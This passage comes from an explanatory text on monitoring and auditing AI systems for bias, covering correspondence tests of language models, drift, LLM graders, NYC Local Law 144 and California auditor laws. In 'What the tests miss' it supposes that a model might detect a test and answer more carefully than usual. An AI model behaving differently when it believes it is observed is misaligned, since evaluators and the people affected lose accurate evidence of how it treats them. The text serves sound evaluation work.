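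Detectors that follow one feature at a time can also miss changes in how features combine, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are self-employed and half live in cities. The self-employed applicants used to be split evenly between city and country, but now they all live in cities. Both proportions are still one half, so a separate chart for each feature would show no change, although the model may judge the new mix of applicants badly.

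A team that monitors only overall accuracy or the model's explanations can miss a change in disparity. *FMMO* (2026) altered the age and race values that a model received. The model's accuracy barely changed, but false positive rates rose by 33% for the protected group and 26% for the privileged one. Age was not among the five most important features before or after the change, according to TreeSHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. A team watching that list would have seen no sign of the problem.

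Running a drift detector separately for each group would catch the fall in group B's income. It would still miss the factory closure described earlier, which does not change the applications and becomes visible only when the repayments stop.

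## Testing language models for bias while they are in use

A lender might also use a language model to suggest loan amounts, summarise applications for its loan officers and write to the people it refuses. The monitors described above count decisions and compare them with outcomes, which works poorly for text because a summary has no single correct version. If the model emphasises one applicant's missed payments and leaves out another's, the log may show only that the officer refused the first.

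Language models also give varying replies to the same request. Many services have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, but setting it to zero does not make the answers stable. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) cites a study in which some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions at that setting. The deployer also often rents the model from a provider, who can change or withdraw it. By August 2026, 10 of the 15 models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) were no longer available to query.

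### A correspondence test, step by step

A correspondence test compares a model's replies with each other, so it can be used when there is no correct answer to check them against. The method comes from labour economics. Researchers sent employers identical CVs under different names, and the white-sounding names received more replies than the Black-sounding ones, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts. A lender could use the same method to check whether its model suggests smaller loans for group B.

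1. Fix the case. The tester writes one realistic application and keeps its income, debts and payment history the same throughout.
2. Choose the names. The tester picks three names that people associate with group A and three that they associate with group B.
3. Call the model repeatedly. The tester sends the application 100 times under each name, in random order, and starts a new conversation each time so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones.
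4. Turn the answers into numbers. Here the number is the suggested loan. For a letter, it might be the length or a score for warmth.
5. Estimate the effect, which is the difference between the two groups' averages.

Suppose the suggestions average $10,000 for group A and $9,600 for group B, with a standard deviation of $2,000 between calls. Dividing the $400 gap by the standard deviation gives a Cohen's d of 0.2, which by convention is a small effect.

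With 300 calls per group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about $80 to $720, so random variation in the model's replies is unlikely to explain the gap. But this interval applies only to the six names tested. Names also suggest age, class and religion, so the model may treat two names from the same group differently. If the averages for names within a group have a standard deviation of $200, the interval widens to between −$50 and $850, and the lender can no longer rule out a gap of zero. Adding names helps more than adding calls per name. Thirty names per group with 10 calls each would give the same precision as three names per group with 1,000 calls each, with a tenth as many calls in total.

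The result of a bias test also depends on how the test signals which group a person belongs to. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group. The cues changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, and the size and direction of the measured bias varied with the cue. A lender whose customers write to it in dialect should therefore test for bias using dialect as well as names.

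An average across many kinds of cases can hide gaps in opposite directions. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports on an experiment with 35,280 generated CVs, covering 98 occupations and six models. The average gap between men's and women's screening scores was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. Even with direct references to gender removed, a classifier could still identify the intended gender of 81% of the CVs.

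### Repeating the test on a live service

To use the test as a monitor, the lender runs it on a schedule, with the same cases and names each time. The test cases should go through the live system, including its instructions and any documents it adds, because a change to any of these can alter the answers. The lender also has to label the test cases in its log, or they will be counted in the selection rates of real applicants.

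Detecting a change takes more calls than detecting a gap, because both runs contain random variation. For an 80% chance of noticing that Cohen's d has changed by an amount δ, each run needs about

n = 8 × (2.8 / δ)²

calls, half of them for each group. That is about 1,600 calls for a change of 0.2 and 6,300 for a change of 0.1. A lender that can afford only a few hundred calls a week can add up the weekly results in a CUSUM chart. It should also repeat the first run soon afterwards, before relying on it as a baseline, to learn how much the results vary when nothing is known to have changed.

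### Three rounds of venture funding

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, used a correspondence test to find out whether an audit of a language model still describes the model a year later. Facchini asked models to act as venture capitalists and decide whether to fund a start-up, and with how many euros. In the main test, every pitch was for the same AI language-learning tool, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The 36 names included three for each gender in each of six origin groups. The six universities were Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and a less prestigious university in each of their countries. Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times.

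Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total. The first run covered models from four providers, and Facchini added Anthropic's model in 2026. In every run, founders from elite universities received more money than other founders, and women received more than men. The table gives these two premiums as Cohen's d for GPT-4.1 and three other models in 2025, and for their successors in 2026.

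| Provider | Elite premium, Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | Female premium, Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic | – | 0.71 | 0.88 | – | 0.41 | 0.50 |

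The elite premium also appeared for products other than the language-learning tool. In October 2026 Facchini added five pitches, from bookkeeping software to second-hand children's clothes, and found a clear premium in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An investor might argue that the premium is fair because a Harvard degree predicts success, and Facchini takes no position on this.

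The bias persisted into the second round, but only one of the four models tested in 2025, GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company that Facchini used had withdrawn DeepSeek's. GPT-4.1's pattern of effects had changed. A positive number for an origin group means that its members received more than white Americans.

| GPT-4.1, Cohen's d | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
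|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China rather than the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in the UK rather than the US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

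The elite premium fell from €16,950 to €12,966, on an average investment of roughly €120,000, and the premium for French names disappeared. If nothing had changed, differences this large across all nine effects would arise by chance only about once in 200 tries. The evidence for any single change is weaker, and none passes a stricter test that accounts for the small number of names and the nine comparisons. The changes for women and for Latinx and Kurdish names may be ordinary variation, since they were less than twice as large as the same model's changes over the five weeks between the last two rounds.

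### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or altering a default setting. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Google did this in October 2026, when it began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the redirect in a changelog, but the model's responses did not indicate it.

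The change in GPT-4.1 looks like version drift, but Facchini could not confirm this from the answers alone. The 2025 records also lack the version name that the service returned with each answer, so the evidence that GPT-4.1 produced those answers comes from the program that made the calls.

A replacement model can also show the same bias in a different form. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the premium for an elite university shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, so an audit of investment size alone would have shown an improvement. Mistral's premium also fell, from €24,084 to €19,691, but more than doubled in Cohen's d. That measure divides the gap by the spread of the amounts, which was much smaller in the new model. Testers should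 report both the gap in money and Cohen's d.

Facchini proposes repeating an audit whenever the model changes, rather than at fixed intervals such as the one year New York allows between audits of hiring tools. A retirement notice, a redirect or a new version name in the responses would each trigger a new audit. Facchini also wants providers to state in every response which version produced it. He suggests auditing a provider's successive models together, because a bias they share will remain when one model replaces another.

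These triggers depend on what the provider discloses, and none of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model. The elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, while the version name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini did only one run in each month and so cannot say whether this was a real change or noise. A deployer would need a small scheduled test as well as the triggers to notice such a shift and check whether it was real.

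### How long published findings last

Many deployers rely on published studies instead of testing a model themselves. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend to the results by release date and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They counted a claim as expired if a fifth or less remained, for example if the trend had reduced a published gap of 10 points to 2 points or less.

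By this rule, 44% of the claims had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Most of the expired claims concerned failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. Queen and Zou classed residual social biases as weakened, meaning they are still present but smaller than the original papers reported. One of the expired claims was that models leave more questions unanswered in Arabic than in English.

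Queen and Zou describe a trend of social biases weakening across many models, and they note that a claim can expire even if the effect remains strong in some of them. This trend is consistent with Facchini's results, in which the elite premium grew at two providers. A lender therefore cannot infer from the trend that its own model has improved.

A bias can also reverse. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with paired CVs and found that the direction of discrimination shifted between the 2023 and 2024 models. Only one of the 14 favoured white-sounding names. The paper suggests providers changed the later stages of training, which shape how a model responds to users. A deployer who had corrected for the older bias, for example by raising the scores of Black candidates, might have made the newer one worse.

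Publication is slow compared with these changes. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) mentions a study that was published three days after it was accepted, but the newest model it tested was already about 287 days old. The paper recommends that researchers name the system they tested, date each claim and publish later results beside the old ones.

### What providers measure

Providers can test their models on real users' requests, which outside testers rarely see. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) compared ChatGPT's replies to the same request from users with different names. The researchers used a second language model, GPT-4o, to look for harmful stereotypes across millions of real requests, so that they did not have to read private chats.

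OpenAI found no difference in the overall quality of replies to users with different names. Names sometimes changed the content, but less than 1% of these differences reflected a harmful stereotype. Such stereotypes occurred in about 0.1% of all cases, and in about 1% in some areas with older models. They were most common in long, open-ended tasks such as writing a story. The study covered mainly English text, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

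A rate of 0.1% is low for any one user, but it means about 1,000 cases in every million. It is also hard to monitor. By the formula for two rates given earlier, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 graded comparisons before the change and another 23,500 after it. A bank with a few hundred chats a day would need months to collect them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also test for political bias, where the groups being compared are people with different political opinions. Anthropic gives its models pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and compares the answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the score reflects how well a model engages with opposing views, and the test also records how often the model refuses to answer. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way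 to measure it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that uses realistic prompts, some neutral and some emotionally charged, but leaves out answers that draw on web searches. According to the company's summary, which the Civic Tech Field Guide reprints under the same title, OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Most often, the models expressed personal opinions, covered one side more fully or adopted the user's heated language. The summary also reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models.

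These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, and both companies have released several generations since. Facchini's tests provide some outside evidence on 2026 models, including the female premiums of 0.50 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.18 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests cover only decisions about start-ups.

### When a model grades the answers

People cannot read millions of replies, so testers often have another language model score them. This grader also makes mistakes, which matter most when the bias it looks for is rare. Suppose a tester compares 100,000 pairs of answers, one written for John and one for Amanda, and 100 of them contain a harmful stereotype. A grader that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pairs will report 90 real cases and 999 false ones. The measured rate will be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

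The tester can cancel many of these errors by hiding the names from the grader. Its false alarms should then split evenly, with about 500 pairs in which Amanda's answer seems to fit a stereotype of women and about 500 in which John's does. Subtracting the number of pairs flagged in one direction from the number flagged in the other leaves roughly the 90 real cases. The tester also has to remove names inside the answers, since a greeting such as "Hi Jill" would reveal whose answer it is.

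Testers also compare graders' scores with human ratings. OpenAI had people rate a set of public chats that its grader had scored, and their ratings matched the grader's more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes. The ratings matched less often for racial and ethnic stereotypes, so the low rate of racial stereotypes measured with the grader is less certain.

Developers can also check a grading model's scores by having another company's model grade the same answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports using OpenAI's GPT-5 to regrade answers to a sample of 250 prompts. The two grading models differed most over Meta's Llama 4. Researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one answer sounded helpful but did not engage with the request. Two grading models can still make the same errors, which only human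 raters would reveal.

Queen and Zou found that graders' preference for longer answers had weakened, but their preference for their own output had strengthened. Self-preference can distort a comparison between providers. It matters less when a tester compares one model's answers to two groups, because it should raise both scores about equally. A preference for length is a bigger problem in that comparison, because a model that writes longer letters to group A would seem to treat that group better.

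The grader can also change while the monitor is running. If the lender's warmth scores jump in the week its provider updates the grader, the letters themselves may be no warmer than before. The lender can check by keeping a fixed set of old letters and having the new grader rescore them.

### What the tests miss

A test with fixed prompts covers only the situations its designers thought of. Facchini cites research in which name-based gaps depended on the rest of the prompt, and a study in which telling a model to ignore information related to discrimination widened a racial gap. A lender that rewrites its instructions to a model should therefore test again, even if the model hasn't changed. Replaying real requests, as OpenAI did, covers more situations, but the rarest may still appear too seldom to measure.

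Most correspondence tests also use a single question and answer. A customer who argues with a chatbot for half an hour may receive different treatment from one who asks once. Kelley, in *Study*, describes research at the University of Arizona in which long conversations exposed weaknesses that one-off questions might have missed, such as giving in to a user's false claims. That work used older models and did not compare groups of people. A tester could apply the method to bias by scripting the same long conversation under different names and comparing how each one ends.

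Models that carry out a task over many steps, known as agents, can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose an agent screens job candidates in 10 stages, and 90% of group A and 88% of group B pass each stage. A test of any one stage would need about 3,800 candidates per group to detect the difference reliably. After all 10 stages, 35% of group A remain but only 28% of group B, so group B's overall pass rate is just below four-fifths of group A's.

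An agent can also develop a bias that was absent at the start. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a hiring game in which language models assigned members of four invented ethnic groups to jobs and learned whether each hire succeeded. All candidates were equally likely to succeed. In the human version of the game, a player who hired a member of the Tufa group as a doctor and saw the hire fail was unlikely to try another Tufa doctor and discover that the failure was bad luck. The language models were more likely than people to form such biases. A test that starts a new conversation for every call would miss this, because the model would have no earlier hires to generalize from. Testers need to run the whole sequence of decisions many times and compare which jobs each group gets.

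A model can pass a bias test without treating people more fairly. Facchini describes a study by Botelho and Wang in which GPT models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but did not make them more likely to win funding. A test that counted only last-place rankings would have shown an improvement.

A model might also detect that it is being tested and answer more carefully than usual. Correspondence tests could be easy to detect because they often use tidy invented cases and names from well-known lists. Real requests with only the name changed are harder to tell from ordinary traffic. The lender can also compare the test results with its live records. If the model treats the test names alike but writes colder letters to real applicants in group B than to those in similar circumstances in group A, the test may be missing bias.

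## Audits by people outside the team

A team that monitors its own system chooses the groups, the metric, the tolerance and the test cases, and it reports to managers who would prefer to hear that nothing is wrong. An outside auditor can question each of those choices. For example, an auditor might ask why a lender has compared selection rates every week for years but never compared true positive rates. An auditor with data from several companies can also find patterns that no single company could see. But an audit describes a system at one point in time, so it is a poor substitute for monitoring.

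### What the auditor can see

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on how much access the company gives.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as advertisements or published figures | Disparities in what anyone can observe | Decisions the company keeps private |
| Queries | How the system answers cases the auditor chooses, such as two applications that differ only in the name | How it treats its real applicants |
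| Scores | How close each case came to the threshold | The same, and the decisions too if the threshold is secret |
| Logs | Selection rates for real people, the effect of staff overrides, and changes over time | What refused applicants would have done |
| Model and training data | Which features and past labels produce a disparity, and whether a less unequal model would work as well | How staff use the output, unless the auditor also has the logs |

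More access to the model does not make up for missing logs. When the self-employed applicant's full income never reached the lender's model, the fault was in the software that fetches her income. An auditor who queried the model with her correct income would get an approval and miss the problem. Even an auditor with the model's code could miss it, but the log shows the income the model received. Companies often withhold logs to protect customers' privacy, as when Meta gave its outside reviewers only totals for each advertisement.

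### Auditing by query

Queries can be slow or expensive, so auditors have reason to use as few as possible. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) designed an audit that stops once the evidence is strong enough. The auditor sets a tolerance, here a gap of 5 percentage points, and sends cases to the system one at a time in random order.

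1. It finds the two selection rates that best explain the answers so far, among all pairs that differ by more than 5 points.
2. It does the same among all pairs that differ by 5 points or less.
3. It divides the likelihood of the answers under the first pair by their likelihood under the second.

If the result reaches 16, the auditor declares a violation. If it falls to 0.21, the auditor declares that the system complies. An audit that reaches neither limit within 4,000 queries ends without a verdict.

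Suppose an auditor queries the lender's system with 200 applicants from each group, and it approves 112 from group A and 88 from group B. The approval rates that best fit these results are 56% and 44%. The best-fitting rates within the tolerance are 52.5% and 47.5%. The results are 2.7 times less likely under those rates, which is too small a difference to end the audit. If the system kept approving applicants at the same rates, the audit would stop at about 560 applicants per group.

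Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared men with women. They used census survey data from California and a common benchmark called Adult. The auditor saw only yes-or-no decisions in some tests, and in others saw the model's probability score or its logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for one model on each dataset.

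| Measure and data | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, California | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Selection rate, Adult | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| True positive rate, California | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (usually no verdict) |
| True positive rate, Adult | 7.5 points | 2,751 (usually no verdict) | 2,757 (usually no verdict) | 2,512 (usually no verdict) |

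On Adult, where the gap in selection rates was far above the tolerance, stopping early saved 95% of the 4,000 queries and gave the right verdict in every run. In California it saved 41%, but a quarter of the runs ended without a verdict. True positive rates on Adult were even harder to test. With decisions only, four-fifths of the runs ended without a verdict, although a conventional test on all 3,362 available cases was right every time. An auditor can therefore use this method to catch large violations with few queries, but should plan for a full sample when the gap may be close to the tolerance.

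Wrong verdicts were rare. The auditor who saw only decisions judged a compliant model non-compliant in one of eight combinations of model, data and measure, and there in only 2 of 20 runs. However, Pitsiorlas and colleagues took their stopping limits from a simpler kind of test and do not prove that these limits control the error rate, whereas the limit in the betting test does control it.

Scores can shorten an audit because they separate near misses from clear refusals. But an audit of scores compares the groups' average scores, not their approval rates. In the earlier example, the lender's average score is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B whatever threshold it uses. The gap in approvals is 12 points with a threshold of 0.4 and 25 points with a threshold of 0.6. An auditor who saw the scores but did not know the threshold could not tell which gap the lender had.

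### When the model changes after the audit

A thorough audit can take several months, and a company may want to change its model before or soon after the auditor reports. Yan and Zhang earlier proposed accepting a new model if it gives the same answers as the old one on a chosen set of cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that those cases reveal so much about the model that any replacement that passes is almost identical to the original, so the company could hardly update anything.

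Ajarra and Basu suggest requiring only that the audited measure stay the same when a company updates its model. The company tells the auditor which family of models it may switch to and supplies a sample of cases with the current model's decisions. The auditor uses the sample to estimate the current gap and to search the family for models with the same gap, a set they call the prospect class. Weak auditing requires the auditor to find one such model, while strong auditing requires finding them all, so that the company knows every update that would leave the finding valid. Ajarra and Basu prove that both are possible when the family contains a finite number of models, but that the guarantees can fail for families of unlimited complexity.

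Suppose an audit finds that the lender approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B, a 12-point gap. If the lender then raises its threshold to 0.6, the gap widens to 25 points and the finding no longer holds. The finding still holds if the lender switches to a new model that approves different people but keeps both groups' approval rates the same.

That second update could still harm group B. If the new model approves 240 of the group's repayers and 200 of its non-repayers, instead of 320 and 120, the selection rate remains 44% but the true positive rate falls from 80% to 60%. The company would need a separate audit of true positive rates to know which updates preserve them. The theory also assumes that the applicants stay the same, so a recession can invalidate a finding even if the model doesn't change. A deployer that rents a language model may also not know what the next version will be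 in time to tell an auditor.

The auditor also has to check that the system being examined is the one in use, because a company can supply a different version by mistake or on purpose. To help guard against this, the company can log the time, inputs, model version, threshold and score of each decision. It can also record a fingerprint of each released model file, which is a short code that changes whenever the file does. The auditor can pick past decisions at random from the log, run the same inputs through the supplied model, and check that the scores match.

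### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms and publication of the audits, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The city council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It covers automated tools that help decide whom to hire or promote. An employer's main duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), are to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

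The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can comply with this law, although it may face a discrimination claim under another law.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and half of each group scores above the median, but group A has all of the top 20 scores. The published ratio would be a perfect 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, nobody from group B gets an interview. An earlier draft of the rules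 compared average scores, which Filippi and colleagues also consider unreliable.

The law does not require error rates, and selection rates alone can hide a large difference in them. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained one of their models on the Adult dataset to select men and women equally often. The two selection rates differed by no more than half a percentage point, but the true positive rates differed by 32 points. Error rates would be hard to calculate for hiring tools anyway, since nobody knows how rejected candidates would have performed.

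Auditors also have to decide much of the method themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. These two kinds of audit could give opposite results if recruiters overrule the tool mostly in favour of one group. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing company, analysed audits under the law in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). They list the reliability of the data and the inclusion of all demographic groups among the unsolved problems.

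### Who complied, and who checked

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that gives the tool's score and the interview equal weight could conclude that it is exempt.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that Groves and colleagues counted only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. This low number is hard to interpret because an employer without a published audit might not use a tool that the law covers, might consider itself exempt or might be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which from its website.

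The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

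The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public postings. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review measures how many employers failed to publish a required one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had restricted it to acting on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

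Enforcement may now become stricter. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm names algorithmic decisions as one of the department's priorities, alongside pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

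### Passing in total and failing by position

The way auditors add up results has a flaw that better enforcement would not correct. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Between 2018 and 2022, all of the applicants played online games made by one vendor, pymetrics, to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

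An earlier study by pymetrics staff pooled all positions and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data, then tested each position separately.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled (white: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.90 | 0.91 |
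| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |

A position counted as having adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the group recommended most often, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

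Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose a tool recommends 40% of group A and 60% of group B for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. If each group splits its applications evenly between the two, the pooled rate is 50% for both groups, although the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.67 for each job. Bana describes roughly this pattern in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026). An average can also hide a gap in one job when the tool recommends both groups equally for the others. If it recommends 60% of both groups for nine jobs, but 60% of group A and 30% of group B for a tenth, the pooled ratio is 0.95 when all ten jobs attract equal numbers of applicants.

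US guidelines on discrimination treat each job separately. New York's guidance, by contrast, allows a vendor to give an auditor data from several employers, and the city's worked example appears to combine all of it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position, but this makes samples smaller, so tests can reliably detect only larger gaps. With 30 Black applicants and many more white ones, a gap would have to be at least about 25 points. Their study probably missed some adverse impact because samples were small and about 60% of applicants had not stated their race.

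These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before release. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and confirmed that its training process included a limit on adverse impact. The disparities may have arisen because real applicants played differently from the people pymetrics used to check its models, but Bommasani and colleagues lacked the development records to investigate.

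Because their data followed applicants from one employer to another, Bommasani and colleagues could also study repeated rejection, which an audit of a single employer would miss. Among people who applied to ten positions, the vendor's models rejected 4% every time, more than chance would predict. In a comparison study, researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms that did not all share a vendor, and repeated rejections were no more common than chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues then ran 939 of the pymetrics applicants through 495 models and found that at least 52 models would have recommended each person, so applicants rejected by every model that actually screened them could have succeeded elsewhere.

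The study does not measure how well applicants would have done the jobs or follow them to the final hiring decision. It also covers one vendor with an unusual method, so tools that read CVs may behave differently. Adverse impact can lead to a legal investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

### Who pays the auditor

The data agreement gave pymetrics no right to edit or veto the research. A commercial auditor is usually in a weaker position, because the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose next year's contract to one who defines the groups or pools the data more favourably.

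California passed two laws on this subject on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to develop criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". These organisations must be free of control by the companies they assess. They may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the fee must not depend on the result. The law does not require audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed the recognised standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

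CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the second law requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They must not seek a job with the company during the audit, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not punish employees for whistleblowing. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants, whom another state board already regulates, can be exempt from some of these rules.

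Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws because they create separate rules for California while national and international standards are still developing. OpenAI supported them. The laws address direct conflicts of interest, but even with a ban on fees that depend on the result, auditors still have an incentive to please companies that could hire them again. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning auditors itself or letting independent researchers repeat the audits. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors of hiring tools to give researchers access, as EU law already requires of very large online platforms.

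### Fair treatment by an unfair system

Even an independent and competent audit can make a system that should not exist look legitimate. Bommasani and colleagues cite critics who doubt that game scores predict success in a job. If those critics are right, a game-based tool that rejects 42% of every group would get perfect ratios under Local Law 144 while turning people away for no good reason. The employer could also cite those ratios to anyone who complained.

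Defenders of audits can reply that this is a fault of narrow audits and that a broader standard would correct it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that calculations alone cannot capture the effects of bias. Its scheme for Local Law 144 therefore adds an assessment of the risks and of how the company governs the tool. An auditor with this wider task can ask what the games have to do with the job and who would be worse off if the employer stopped using them.

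The auditor's mandate limits what an outside audit can achieve. A company that commissions an audit can leave the tool's purpose out of the contract, and an auditor who concludes that nobody should use the tool usually has no power to withdraw it. New York City's Local Law 144 does not require a finding that the tool predicts job performance or a justification for using it, so a good impact ratio published under that law is evidence only about selection rates.

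## Correcting a system's decisions without retraining it

An alarm or a critical audit reduces bias only if someone then changes the system's decisions. Retraining can take weeks, so organisations also need ways to change decisions without changing the model. In rough order of severity, a lender can move a threshold, recalibrate its scores, send some cases to staff, return to an earlier version of the system or switch it off. It can also add software that adjusts decisions continuously, as Meta did for advertisements.

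### Moving a threshold

The lender in the earlier example approves 560 applicants in group A and 440 in group B, which leaves group B eight approvals short of a ratio of 0.8. A modest change to the shared threshold would not close this gap. If the lender also approved applicants who score 0.3, it would approve 940 people in group A and 560 in group B, and the ratio would fall to 0.6, because group A has far more applicants with that score. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would reduce the ratio even further. To reach 0.8, the lender would have to treat the groups differently, for example by approving eight of the 120 applicants in group B who score 0.3.

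Those eight people get loans, but on average only 2.4 of them would repay. Precision in group B falls from 72.7% to 72.0%, and the true positive rate rises from 80% to 80.6%. Some borrowers may regret the loan. By the figures in Liu and colleagues' simulation of lending, these loans would lower the borrowers' credit scores by an average of 82.5 points.

The lender could also reach 0.8 by refusing ten more people in group A, since 440 / 550 is 0.8. This is called levelling down, and it helps nobody in group B. A lender that reports only the ratio could hide which method it used.

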